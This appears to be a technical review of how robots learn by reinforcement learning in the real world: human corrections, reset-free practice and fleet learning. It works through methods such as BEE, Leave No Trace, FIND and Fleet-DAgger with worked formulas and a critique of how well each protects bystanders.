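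Suppose the value function predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs 40 more seconds. One second later, after a good grasp, the prediction is 30 seconds. It would normally have fallen by one second but fell by ten, so the grasp has an advantage of nine seconds. If the robot drops the shirt instead and the prediction rises to 60 seconds, the advantage is −21 seconds.

RECAP labels each action's advantage as good or bad, and the VLA learns to produce actions that match the label. When the robot works by itself, the VLA is always given the "good" label. Failed runs can therefore stay in the training data without teaching the VLA to repeat them.

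Human corrections go into the same dataset as the autonomous runs, and RECAP counts them as good actions. This is convenient, but the *Q-OIL* experiments showed that corrections are not always good.

Physical Intelligence used RECAP to train robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. It reports that throughput more than doubled on some of the hardest tasks and failures fell by roughly half. Wang and colleagues call the gains on individual tasks substantial but object that the method is slow, because it alternates between collecting data, training and redeploying. They prefer to update the policy during deployment, using a fleet of robots.

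The slow cycle benefits people near the robot because the policy doesn't change while it collects data. Developers can test each version before it runs near anyone, and the supervisor has time to learn how it tends to behave.

### Learning where corrections agree

Zhao and colleagues designed BEE for corrections that are only partly reliable. If several corrections turn one joint of an arm by nearly the same amount and another by a different amount each time, the first joint probably matters for the task, and the differences in the second may be accidental. When they measured this for the phone charger, the spread of the corrections was about three times as large in the most variable joint as in the most consistent one.

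BEE leaves the VLA itself unchanged. The VLA proposes a short sequence of actions, and a small second policy learns to adjust it. A separate network, the correction model, trains only on takeovers. For each number i in the action, it predicts the value a human would correct the proposal to, âᵢ, and how much such corrections vary, σᵢ. The small policy then looks for actions with a high Q that also stay fairly close to the VLA's proposal and satisfy

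(1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ 0.3

where D is how many numbers the action contains.

For example, an action might consist of two numbers, with σ equal to 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. If the policy departs from the predicted correction by 0.1 in the first number, the left side is 0.5, which exceeds the limit. The same departure in the second gives about 0.06, well within the limit. The policy therefore stays close to the human where people agree and can look for better actions where they don't.

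Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of robot episodes, 90 for each real task and 45 for a simulated one. RLT also learns adjustments to a frozen VLA, but it doesn't model how consistent the corrections are. DSRL changes the random noise from which the VLA generates its actions and takes no corrections.

| Task | VLA before training | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
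| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning cloth on a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

The snack result is the most impressive, since the VLA had never managed that task before. The average needs careful interpretation because the phone and cloth scores cover only the final, delicate phase of each task, and RLT reached 96.7% on phone charging when it had about three times as much data.

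In this comparison, HIL-SERL scored 0% on the snack and bowl tasks, and the operator was in control more than 90% of the time. This is consistent with the 2024 results. HIL-SERL trains from scratch, and its policy for the memory-module task needed at least 320 attempts of no more than ten seconds each. BEE's tasks take up to a minute, and its VLA had already trained on 200 to 900 demonstrations per task. With so few attempts available, starting from a policy already trained on demonstrations clearly helps.

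The only protection for people that Zhao and colleagues describe is an operator who takes over when the robot is about to fail in a way it can't recover from. Other parts of the design restrict exploration. The random noise added to the actions is small, and in the phone and cloth tasks the learner can adjust only one of the two arms, and only in the final phase. Zhao and colleagues report that BEE moved smoothly from the first episodes, whereas RLT jittered early in training.

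However, training only penalises the policy for exceeding the limit in the formula. Nothing blocks an action that exceeds it, and violations continued throughout training, so it is not a safety limit. The correction model is also less reliable where corrections are sparse. Most logs would contain very few takeovers to protect a passer-by, so its predictions would be least reliable for the corrections that matter most for safety.

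### Replacing the corrector with software

All these systems need someone to watch the robot for hours. Liu, Yu and colleagues looked at why HIL-SERL's operators have to intervene. The policy may hover around one spot, its critic may wrongly assign higher values to moving away from the target, or the arm may run into an obstacle or get stuck against the object it is handling. In most of these cases, the operator has to get a stalled robot moving again.

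Their system, AutoSERL, does this with rules based on one demonstration. If the gripper strays more than two centimetres from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, the software steers it back. If the gripper gets stuck near the object, the software moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that these rules also prevent collisions, because the demonstration kept clear of obstacles. That is reasonable for a fixed obstacle such as a table edge, but a person can walk into a path that was clear during the demonstration.

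Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, replace the rules with learned estimates. A network trained on successful and failed runs estimates the robot's progress V, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. The software then calculates a risk score

R = (1 − V) × Σ γᵣⁱ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

where ΔVᵢ is the progress made i steps ago, ε is the progress it expects per step, and γᵣ gives older steps less weight. Suppose V is 0.4, ε is 0.02 and γᵣ is 0.9. If the robot has made no progress in the last three steps, R is about 0.033, and if it has kept to the expected pace, R is zero. When the score gets too high, the software searches its memory of earlier interventions for a similar situation, and a recovery policy moves the robot towards the better state that followed.

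As in ThriftyDAgger, "risk" here means the risk of task failure, so the score can stay near zero while someone's hand is in the robot arm's path. Deng and colleagues designed the system for safe but unproductive attempts, and say that people are still needed for rare or unsafe failures. In all their experiments, an operator could take over with a SpaceMouse.

Across five tasks, adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 trials per task that could easily be chance. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, supports this reading. It compared the two methods again with 60 trials on each of five tasks, two of them new, and both succeeded 83.67% of the time. UniIntervene again needed much less human control, 18.84% of steps against 54.03% without it. In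 the same comparison, AutoSERL succeeded 73.67% of the time and needed human control for 14.29% of steps, because its rules couldn't get the robot out of every failure.

UniIntervene++ learns to pass control between the policy, a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path, and a program of scripted movements for the task. It reached 89.67%, with a person in control for only 0.77% of steps. Automatic helpers controlled more than half of all training steps. When Lin and colleagues removed the scripted program, the policy never learned either of the two tasks they tried.

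This system still relies on human override as its final safeguard. People used it mainly early in training, when the policy could still enter unsafe states. In one task, moving a ring, the operator controlled the arm for about 24 seconds in 131 minutes of training. Someone had to stay ready to intervene for the other two hours or so, and people are bad at staying alert for emergencies that rarely happen.

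## Reset-free learning: practice without someone restoring the scene

Most of the systems described so far also need someone to reset the scene. Ordinary reinforcement learning divides practice into attempts that all begin from roughly the same state, so on a real robot a person or a machine has to restore that state after each one. In HIL-SERL's Jenga task, a person had to reach into the workspace about 500 times to do this.

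In reset-free learning, the robot either restores the scene itself or starts each attempt from wherever the last one ended. This saves a lot of work, but it also means nobody has to be in the room, and the person doing the resets was the one most likely to notice that the arm had hit something.

### What a reset costs

The most obvious problem with manual resets is waiting. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) points out that data collection stops until someone restores the scene, and describes this as a bigger bottleneck than the robot's speed. Developers can automate the reset, but that takes work too. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot hand that learned to rotate balls. The hand's developers put a funnel under it to catch dropped balls, added a second robot arm to pick them up, and wrote a script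 for that arm.

Simply leaving out the resets doesn't work well, because they also give the learner useful variety. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' simulated tasks, a policy had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Without resets, once the ball was in the cup, the policy earned the maximum reward by keeping it there, so it never learned to catch a ball that started below. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar with a simulated hand that repositions an object. The object stayed close to its target during training, but the policy did badly in tests where the object started elsewhere.

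Resets also limit where a robot goes. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot to reach one corner of an arena. With resets, it mostly explored the area between the start and the goal. Without them, a method designed for thorough exploration covered the whole arena evenly. Yang and colleagues periodically send the robot back to starting and goal states, because exploring irrelevant areas wastes data. In a shared building, those areas may also have people in them.

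### Learning to undo the task

Leave No Trace trains two policies that take turns controlling the same robot. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy brings everything back to the start. The reset policy has its own reward, which is highest near the starting state.

The software also uses the reset policy to check the forward policy. Before the robot executes an action a in state s, the software requires that

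Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

where Q_reset is the reset policy's estimated return after that action and Q_min is a threshold chosen by the developers. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, Q_reset is roughly the probability that the robot can still get back. When the estimate is too low, the software discards the action and hands control to the reset policy. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort.

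Suppose a robot is pushing a puck near the edge of a table. The chance of getting the puck back is 0.8 after a gentle push and 0.2 after a hard one. With the threshold Q_min set to 0.4, the software allows the gentle push and aborts the hard one.

These estimates can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states, so the software trains an ensemble, usually of 20 networks. It can abort if any estimate falls below the threshold, if the average does, or only if all of them do. With estimates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and a threshold of 0.4, only the first rule would trigger an abort.

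A person still has to help if the robot gets stuck. The software requests a manual reset after the reset policy has failed N times in a row, although a better policy might have recovered. A larger N means fewer requests, but also more time spent learning nothing in a state the robot can't leave.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method in simulation. In the puck-pushing task, it eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly. In a task where a running robot could fall off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets and also earned a higher reward, partly because the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom. In a small grid world, raising the threshold Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

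With a single network instead of an ensemble, the robot failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many manual resets. The ensemble probably didn't help by making the robot more cautious, because in the simulated robot tasks it made little difference whether the software used the ensemble's lowest, average or highest estimate. In the grid world, the more cautious rules kept the learner from exploring enough to solve the task when the threshold was high.

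Zhu and colleagues object that the method is hard to use on real hardware because it depends on reliably detecting whether a reset has succeeded. A simulator can report the puck's exact position, but a real robot has to infer it from its cameras. They also object that the method still requires manual resets.

### Looking for unfamiliar states

Zhu and colleagues say that to learn by itself outside a specially equipped laboratory, a robot has to learn from its own sensors, score its own attempts, and manage without resets. In their system, R3L, a user provides pictures of the finished task, and a classifier trained on those pictures supplies the reward.

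R3L replaces the reset policy with a perturbation controller, which alternates with the task policy and earns reward for reaching states that the robot has rarely seen. This controller disturbs the scene so that the task policy has to succeed from many different starts, whereas Leave No Trace brings the robot back to the same start each time. In simulation, the hardest task also required a network that compresses the camera images into a simpler description.

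The hardware tests used a three-fingered robot hand and one camera, but not the image compression. The hand learned to turn a valve to within 15 degrees of its target in 17 hours, and to slide beads along a rod to within 2 centimetres in 5 hours. The policies succeeded from nearly all the starting positions tested, but failed from most of them without the perturbation controller.

After supplying the pictures, Zhu and colleagues left the robot unattended. That seems reasonable for a small robot hand working on a fixed object, but rewarding novelty could be a problem for a large arm near people. After a robot has practised alone for hours, a person's hand in the camera image is very unfamiliar, so the perturbation controller could earn reward by moving in ways that bring the person's hand into view or make it react. Zhu and colleagues leave safe operation to future work.

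### Tasks that reset one another

A robot learning several tasks can sometimes use one to set up another. *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2021) tried this with a four-fingered hand on a robot arm. The hand had to pick up a three-pronged object and rotate it in the palm, which is hard to practise because the hand keeps dropping the object.

The designers divided the robot's job into four tasks: moving the object to the middle of the table, picking it up, flipping it into the palm, and rotating it there. They also wrote a rule, called a task graph, that the software uses to choose a task for the current state. If the hand drops the object while rotating it, the software switches to the first task and the robot works back towards rotating it. Each task has its own policy, trained on its own data, so the robot still gets useful practice after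 a drop. Early in training, the robot spent most of its time moving the object back to the middle.

The robot learned all four tasks in about 60 hours without human intervention, and the finished policy succeeded in rotating the object 70% of the time. In a second experiment, it took about 25 hours to learn to insert a pipe into an attachment on a wall, with a success rate above 60%. Gupta and colleagues say the user only had to position the objects and switch the robot on.

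These runs are impressive for 2021. But if a passer-by came within reach once every ten hours, for example, the longer run would include six visits with nobody there to stop the arm. The tasks in the graph all concern the object, so none of them requires the robot to wait until a person has moved away.

### Easier starts, learned undoing and calls for help

Going all the way back to the start can waste time when the policy can't yet do the task from there. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, introduced VaPRL, which begins with easier starting states and makes them gradually harder. For a goal g, it picks the state s that is closest to the original start while still satisfying

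V(s, g) ≥ ε

where V is the policy's estimated return when it tries to reach g from s, and ε is a fixed threshold. Suppose a robot has to slide a mug 60 centimetres. If V is 0.9 from 10 centimetres away, 0.7 from 20 and 0.3 from 40, and ε is 0.5, the robot practises from 20 centimetres. As it improves, the starting point moves back towards 60.

In three simulated tasks, VaPRL learned faster than both a forward-and-reset method and R3L. Sharma and colleagues report that it needed fewer than 20 resets in total, 500 to 1,000 times fewer than ordinary training. Those ratios mostly follow from the experiment's design, which scheduled a reset every 200 or 400 steps for ordinary training and every 200,000 or 400,000 steps for the reset-free methods. The more important result is that VaPRL could learn well with so few resets. Sharma and colleagues restricted it to tasks in which the robot can't get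 permanently stuck, and suggest adding walls to keep objects within reach.

MEDAL++, from 2023, also learns to do a task and undo it. According to Yang and colleagues, the MEDAL methods train the undoing policy to reach states that appear in human demonstrations, whereas Leave No Trace trains it to return to the original starting state. The MEDAL approach gives the robot more varied starting points that are still relevant to the task, but someone has to record the demonstrations first.

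PAINT, from 2022, learns to recognise irreversible states and asks for help when it reaches one. This could save the robot minutes of pushing at a jammed object. If each failed reset attempt takes 48 seconds and N is 4, Leave No Trace spends more than three minutes on failed resets before it calls anyone. But PAINT decides whether to ask for help based on whether practice can continue, so it could go on practising after hurting someone if the scene was still usable.

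Another option is to give the helper's job to a second robot. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Robot-Trains-Robot (2025), in which a robotic teacher provides resets, rewards, safety support and a training schedule for a humanoid. The support presumably protects the humanoid from falls. Using a robotic teacher could also keep human helpers away from a heavy machine that is likely to fall, though anyone who does enter the area has to avoid two moving robots instead of one.

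### Choosing a task to suit the scene

Fang and colleagues' own system, FIND, looks at the current scene, however messy, and picks a task that is possible from there, rather than trying to restore a particular scene. They argue that a robot able to tidy up any mess would already have most of the skills it is supposed to be learning.

The robot arm has eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. A model that processes images and text works out which tasks are possible. The software then favours those the robot has recently done badly, giving each one the weight

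w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is the recent success rate and ε is a small minimum, so that no task disappears from practice. If the robot can either close the drawer, with p at 0.9, or hang up the mug, with p at 0.4, the weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so it practises with the mug about 86% of the time.

The same model then compares pictures taken before and after the attempt to determine whether the task succeeded, and the result is used as the reward. As in BEE, a second policy learns small corrections to the actions of a fixed VLA, and the robot uses them only when the critic predicts that they will help.

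In five separate runs, average success across the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by human evaluators. Fang and colleagues ran 20 trials of each task per run, or 800 trials at each stage, so the improvement is well supported. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to step in 30 times: 21 times because an object had landed in an awkward position, seven because objects were hard to separate, and two because something was out of reach. The robot went about 12 minutes between interventions on average, and 48 minutes at most.

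Going by these numbers, FIND still needs someone nearby, but that person no longer has to watch. Fang and colleagues don't describe any protection for bystanders. The scoring method is also a safety weakness, because it leaves out everything that happens between the two pictures. As in the earlier cup example, an attempt that ends well scores 1 even if the arm hit someone's hand on the way. This weakness doesn't come from misjudged pictures, since the model FIND uses matched human labels on all 100 pairs in a test.

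### What 51 minutes of practice cost

Counting human resets leaves out the time and joint movement taken up by attempts the robot makes by itself. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured both on a small arm they assembled from printed parts and hobby motors. One policy moves a cube from the table to a tray, and another moves it back. After every attempt, the software records the time, how far the joints moved, and whether a person had to help.

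They propose scoring each attempt as

y − (λ_t t + λ_d d + λ_h h)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, t is the time taken, d is the total joint movement, and h is the number of human interventions. The λs set how much each cost matters. If the policies were still learning, y would be replaced by the improvement in the robot's ability. In this experiment the policies were fixed, so the results are about the cost of practice rather than how much a robot learns from it.

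In a ten-minute trial session, failed attempts took up 56% of the time the policies were running. At the end, the arm failed twice in a row to pick up the cube, hovering a centimetre or two above it. The software would have kept starting new attempts, each lasting up to 48 seconds, because it had no rule for stopping after repeated failures.

The obvious remedy is a limit on retries, similar to N in Leave No Trace. Telrandhe and Sharma therefore compared a feasibility rule with a retry limit. Under the feasibility rule, the robot attempts whichever task is possible and calls a person only if the cube is out of place. Under the retry limit, it also calls a person after two failures in a row.

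| | Feasibility rule | Retry limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 | 2 |
| Robot time | 30.9 minutes | 20.1 minutes |
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 (79%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Policy running time lost to failures | 27% | 36% |
| Human interventions | 5 | 6 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 seconds | 10.4 seconds |

The retry limit looks worse in every row that compares performance, but neither of the main differences is statistically significant. If the rules were equally good, a gap in success at least this large would occur by chance about 21% of the time (p = 0.21), and a gap in the share of time lost to failures about 40% of the time (p = 0.40). There were only five sessions, and Telrandhe and Sharma repaired the arm's wrist after the first two. Most of the extra human time came from cubes the robot knocked out of reach, including one repair that took 130 seconds, and very little came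 from the retry limit itself.

Giving up early didn't help, perhaps because failures didn't seem to come in runs. In the records, after failing to put the cube in the tray, the robot succeeded on its next try 8 times out of 13 (62%), compared with 60% overall. There was therefore no reason to expect a person's help to improve the next attempt.

Telrandhe and Sharma also worked out when help would be worth its cost. A success took about 50 seconds of robot time, and a requested reset took 8.8 seconds of human time. If both kinds of time are equally valuable, the robot should ask for help when

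50 × (p_fresh − p_now) > 8.8

where p_fresh is the chance of success after a reset and p_now is the chance without one. If p_fresh is 0.6, the robot should ask once p_now falls below about 0.42. When they applied this rule to the recorded attempts, it never asked for help, even with human time valued at a twentieth as much. They haven't yet tried it on the robot.

In one session, the arm twice began an attempt while somebody was still moving the cube by hand. Telrandhe and Sharma excluded both attempts because they lasted less than two seconds, too short for either policy to do anything useful. That is the right decision for comparing the two rules, but the attempts are relevant to safety. The software had recorded both as successes, since including them would change the retry limit's result from 21 successes in 32 attempts to 23 in 34. This arm is small and probably couldn't do much damage,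 but if it were an industrial arm, a safety investigator would want to see these two attempts first.

### Can a reversible action still hurt someone?

Eysenbach and colleagues start from the intuition that reversible actions are safe because the robot can always undo them. This holds for a puck on a table, but when an action affects people, its safety depends on what the robot has to restore.

Suppose a robot arm hits someone's shoulder while moving a cube. The person steps back, the cube is still on the table, and the arm can easily return to its starting position. Q_reset could be close to 1 both before and after the impact, because the reset reward doesn't depend on whether anyone is hurt. If the arm instead drops the cube behind a cupboard, Q_reset falls to almost zero even though nobody is hurt. An early abort based on Q_reset would therefore stop the arm from losing the cube but not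 from hitting the person.

The estimate also depends on the robot's own experience. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. It might therefore never learn to avoid hitting a person, because if the person walks away and the reset policy then succeeds, the data show only a successful reset. An ensemble helps little here, because all 20 networks learn from the same data.

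An early abort hands control to the reset policy, which is also still being trained, and the arm starts moving back instead of stopping. If someone has stepped in behind the arm, moving back could be more dangerous than moving forward. Stopping before contact, which a later section covers, is a separate function and shouldn't depend on whether the robot can undo its last action.

Some of this can be fixed. Eysenbach and colleagues treat all manual resets as equally bad, but suggest that a future version could weight them differently, so that breaking a wine glass counts for more than pushing a block out of reach. Developers could also count any contact with a person as a failed reset. The robot would need a contact sensor, and the estimate would still need examples to learn from. Safety critics, which estimate the risk of a violation directly, have the same problem.

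### Fewer emergencies and fewer hands in the workspace

Avoiding irreversible states probably prevents some injuries. A broken glass leaves sharp pieces, a spilled pan can burn someone, and a robot that falls down the stairs may land on a person. A robot that has learned to avoid these situations will also need fewer emergency interventions, which helps because people react slowly.

With fewer resets, people also spend less time within the robot's reach. Someone reached in 30 times over FIND's 456 attempts, about 93% fewer than if they had restored the scene after each one. The two attempts that began while a hand was on the cube show that a reset can create a risk.

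| System | Tested on | Practice time | Human help during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave No Trace | Simulation | Not applicable | Half as many manual resets as ordinary training, in the pushing task |
| R3L | Real robot hand | 17 and 5 hours | None reported |
| Mutually resetting tasks | Real hand and arm | About 60 and 25 hours | None reported |
| VaPRL | Simulation | Not applicable | Fewer than 20 scheduled resets |
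| FIND | Real arm | 6 hours | 30 interventions |
| *Practice Is Not Free* | Real small arm | 51 minutes | 11 interventions, including setup |

The strongest safety benefit of reset-free practice is that it can take place in a locked room. HIL-SERL needs an operator close enough to watch and correct the robot. A system that can run for 60 hours by itself could do so behind a fence, with a switch that cuts the motors when the gate opens, so its mistakes would damage only equipment. FIND isn't ready for this, because someone would have to open the gate every 12 minutes on average. In a home, the robot could practise while everyone is out, but it would need a reliable way to stop when somebody comes back.

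## Fleets that learn from operator takeovers and shared experience

A robot that practises alone learns only from what happens in its own workspace. In a fleet, many robots run the same policy and pool their recordings, so a robot in one building can benefit from a mistake made in another.

All the robots start with the same policy. When one gets into trouble, a person takes over, often by remote control, and later hands control back. The robots upload their recordings to a central computer, which trains a new version of the policy on all the recordings and sends it to the whole fleet.

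Since a few people look after many robots, two robots may need the same person at once. A mistake in training can also reach every robot within minutes.

### Dividing a few supervisors among many robots

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies which robot a free supervisor should help. N robots share M supervisors, with N much larger than M, and each supervisor can help only one robot at a time. Software gives every robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free. Supervisors stay with a robot for a minimum time so that they don't keep switching between robots.

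Fleet-DAgger is a family of methods that differ in how they calculate the score. Hoque and colleagues' preferred version helps robots in this order:

1. robots that have broken a constraint and can't continue, such as a walking robot that has fallen over
2. robots in unfamiliar situations, where an ensemble of networks disagrees about what to do
3. robots that are likely to break a constraint soon, according to a learned estimate

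Early in training, robots that have broken a constraint have to wait for a supervisor. The policy is still so poor that they would soon fail again, so supervisors' time is better spent teaching the other robots. This makes sense for a fallen robot in a simulator, but if the constraint were about touching people, an arm could stay pressed against someone during the wait.

To compare methods, Hoque and colleagues propose a measure called return on human effort:

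(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

Each completed task earns a reward of 1, and human time is measured in hundreds of time steps. Suppose 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 2,000 tasks, and the supervisors spend 5,000 steps helping them. The return is 0.1 × 2,000 / 51, or about 3.9. If the fleet completes the same number of tasks with half as much help, the return rises to about 7.7.

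The formula doesn't include injuries or unanswered calls for help, so a fleet could score well by ignoring alarms that don't affect its tasks. Hoque and colleagues mention minimising constraint violations as another possible goal for safety-critical settings. That would be the better goal around people, provided the constraints covered contact with them.

They tested the methods on 100 simulated robots with ten simulated supervisors. Their preferred version had the highest return on all three tasks, up to 8.8 times that of the other methods. It also led to more resets in one task, turning a cube in a robot hand, perhaps because the robots kept dropping the cube after each reset. In a test with four real arms and two people, it did only slightly better than the other methods. One reason may be that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, so the networks can disagree even when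 the robot doesn't need help.

### When two robots need help at once

Suppose one supervisor looks after ten robots. Each robot asks for help about once every ten minutes, and a takeover lasts 20 seconds on average. The supervisor is busy for

10 × 20 / 600 = 1/3

of the time. If requests arrive at random, about a third of them come while the supervisor is helping another robot.

Suppose robot A has jammed a drawer and the supervisor begins a 20-second takeover. Five seconds later, robot B raises an alarm because someone is walking towards its arm. If the supervisor finishes with A first, B waits 15 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 21 metres. A priority score helps only if the supervisor is allowed to leave A before finishing, and Fleet-DAgger's minimum takeover time may prevent that.

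The standard formula for a queue like this, with takeovers of varying length, gives an average wait of ten seconds. If two supervisors share 20 robots, each has the same workload as before, but the average wait falls to 2.5 seconds and only one request in six has to wait. A larger fleet can therefore shorten waits by pooling its supervisors.

That advantage depends on the robots needing help at different times. If a bad update makes every robot request help twice as often, the average wait for the single supervisor grows to 40 seconds. If they request it three times as often, requests arrive as fast as the supervisor can handle them and the queue keeps growing.

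Hoque and colleagues assume that supervisors always understand every robot's situation, switch between robots instantly and have no network delay. Real supervisors need time to work out what they are looking at, so real waits would be longer than those above. A queue is a reasonable way to decide which robot is taught first, but it can't protect someone who is about to walk into a robot's arm, so the robot should stop by itself before it joins the queue.

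### Monitors that predict trouble

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, a system designed to call a supervisor before anything goes wrong, which gives the supervisor more time to respond. It uses a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show over the next few steps. The model predicts several possible futures in compressed form, and two monitors examine them.

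The failure monitor checks for situations that resemble the moments just before earlier takeovers. The original Sirius gave these moments zero weight in training, whereas Sirius-Fleet uses them as examples of failure. The novelty monitor groups familiar situations into clusters and measures how far predicted situations are from the nearest cluster. If either monitor raises an alarm, a person starts watching and decides whether to take over.

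In a simulated coffee-making task, the two monitors' combined alarms matched a human supervisor's interventions with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for the failure monitor alone and 85.1% for the novelty monitor alone.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 12 simulated and 10 real tasks over three rounds. People supervised the whole first round because the monitors had no takeovers to learn from yet. In later rounds, people watched only after an alarm. With human help, the robots completed more than 95% of tasks. The policy's success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real robots.

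The novelty monitor becomes less sensitive on tasks where people rarely intervene, which saves their time as the policy improves. But after the first round, people intervene only when an alarm alerts them. If the monitors miss a dangerous situation, no one intervenes, and the software counts this as a sign that the robot is doing well. It may then raise the threshold, causing the monitors to miss more. Developers could guard against this by having someone watch a random sample of attempts that triggered no alarm.

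The experiments used five operators, one type of arm and slow tasks in which mistakes are easy to correct by remote control. Liu and colleagues say that faster tasks could be difficult. Moving people pose a similar difficulty because the world model would have to predict where they will go next.

### Sixteen robots with one learner

Sirius-Fleet trains between rounds, while more recent systems train as the robots work. SOP, a 2026 system by Pan and colleagues, connects a fleet to a learner in the cloud, which trains on the robots' attempts and human interventions and keeps sending the robots new versions of the policy. Wang and colleagues built Learning While Deploying on top of SOP, adding reinforcement learning so that the policy could also learn from failures.

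The fleet of 16 two-armed robots worked on eight tasks. Four involved restocking grocery shelves, a freezer and a cooler. The other four, making tea, juice and cocktails and packing shoes, typically took three to five minutes each. Training began with 652.5 hours of recordings, about a third of them failures. Most of the failures were "play" data, in which a person deliberately explored ways for the task to go wrong. The fleet then practised for four hours and collected about 60 robot-hours of new data. Operators took over when they thought a robot needed correction.

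Long tasks are hard to learn from a reward that comes only at the end. At 30 steps per second, a four-minute task has 7,200 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the reward for success would be discounted to practically nothing at the first step, so Wang and colleagues use 0.9999, which keeps about 49% of its value.

The new method also changes how the learner estimates the value of a situation. Suppose the data contain ten actions taken in the same position, eight with an estimated value of 0.3 and two with 0.9. The average is 0.42. The new method instead takes a high quantile of the whole distribution, here 0.9, so its estimate is based on the better recorded actions. The estimate becomes more cautious when the values are widely spread. This optimism helps the policy find rare successes, but a safety estimate should give more weight to rare bad outcomes.

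The table shows the average scores, with 1 as the maximum.

| Training method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, before fleet practice | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after fleet practice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues call the final score a 95% average success rate, but it combines two kinds of score. A grocery attempt either succeeds or fails, while a long task gets partial credit for each step. Robots can therefore score 0.91 on long tasks while finishing fewer than 91% of them. For example, if a task has seven steps and each succeeds independently 91% of the time, only about 52% of attempts succeed at every step.

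Learning While Deploying also started with about 316 hours of play and earlier robot attempts that HG-DAgger and RECAP didn't use. Being able to learn from such data is one of its strengths, but the table can't show how much of its gain over them came from the method and how much from the extra data. The improvement from 0.88 to 0.95 is better evidence that practice by the fleet helped.

Wang and colleagues varied the shelves, clutter and store layouts, but they don't describe any shoppers near the robots. The people they describe are operators, who take over, and evaluators, who score the results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't explicitly model safety.

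### Ninety-six robots without new corrections

Takeovers are hard to scale because each one needs a skilled operator. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses human corrections only to train the starting policy. The robots then learn from their own successful attempts, an approach the paper calls Collective Experience Learning.

Copying successful attempts is simple, but most of each one shows things the policy can already do, so the method uses failures to find the parts that merit more training. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and searches the successful attempts for similar moments. It usually selects the ten closest matches, adds a second of recording before and after each, and trains the policy on those segments more often.

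Each short sequence of actions has a priority w, which changes after a search:

new w = 0.88 × old w + overlap

The overlap is the fraction of the sequence inside each selected segment, summed over the segments. A priority of 0.5 rises to 1.44 if the sequence lies fully inside one segment and falls to 0.44 if it lies outside all of them. The first sequence is then about 3.3 times as likely to appear in training.

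The robots' success rates over 120 trials per task were as follows:

| Task | Robots in training | Starting policy | After fleet learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Phone packaging takes two to three minutes and involves placing five items in a box in the right order. The final policy failed twice in 120 attempts, so its true failure rate could be up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. It did better than people controlling the robot remotely, who succeeded in 75% of attempts. Yu and colleagues tested every policy on two robots that were not used in training, so the results are good evidence that the skill transfers to other robots of the same model.

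The experiments don't show how much the number of robots matters in itself. Training on phone packaging with 16 robots gave 86.7%, but each robot practised for the same length of time in both experiments, so the 96-robot fleet also collected far more data. A smaller fleet running for longer might have done as well.

The system no longer needed anyone to demonstrate the task, but it still needed operators close to the robots, which all worked at one collection site. The operators labelled each attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and monitored the robots' safety. In one run, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in just under seven hours, or about 24 a minute. If people did all the resets by hand, somebody reached into a robot's workspace every two or three seconds on average. The robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch.

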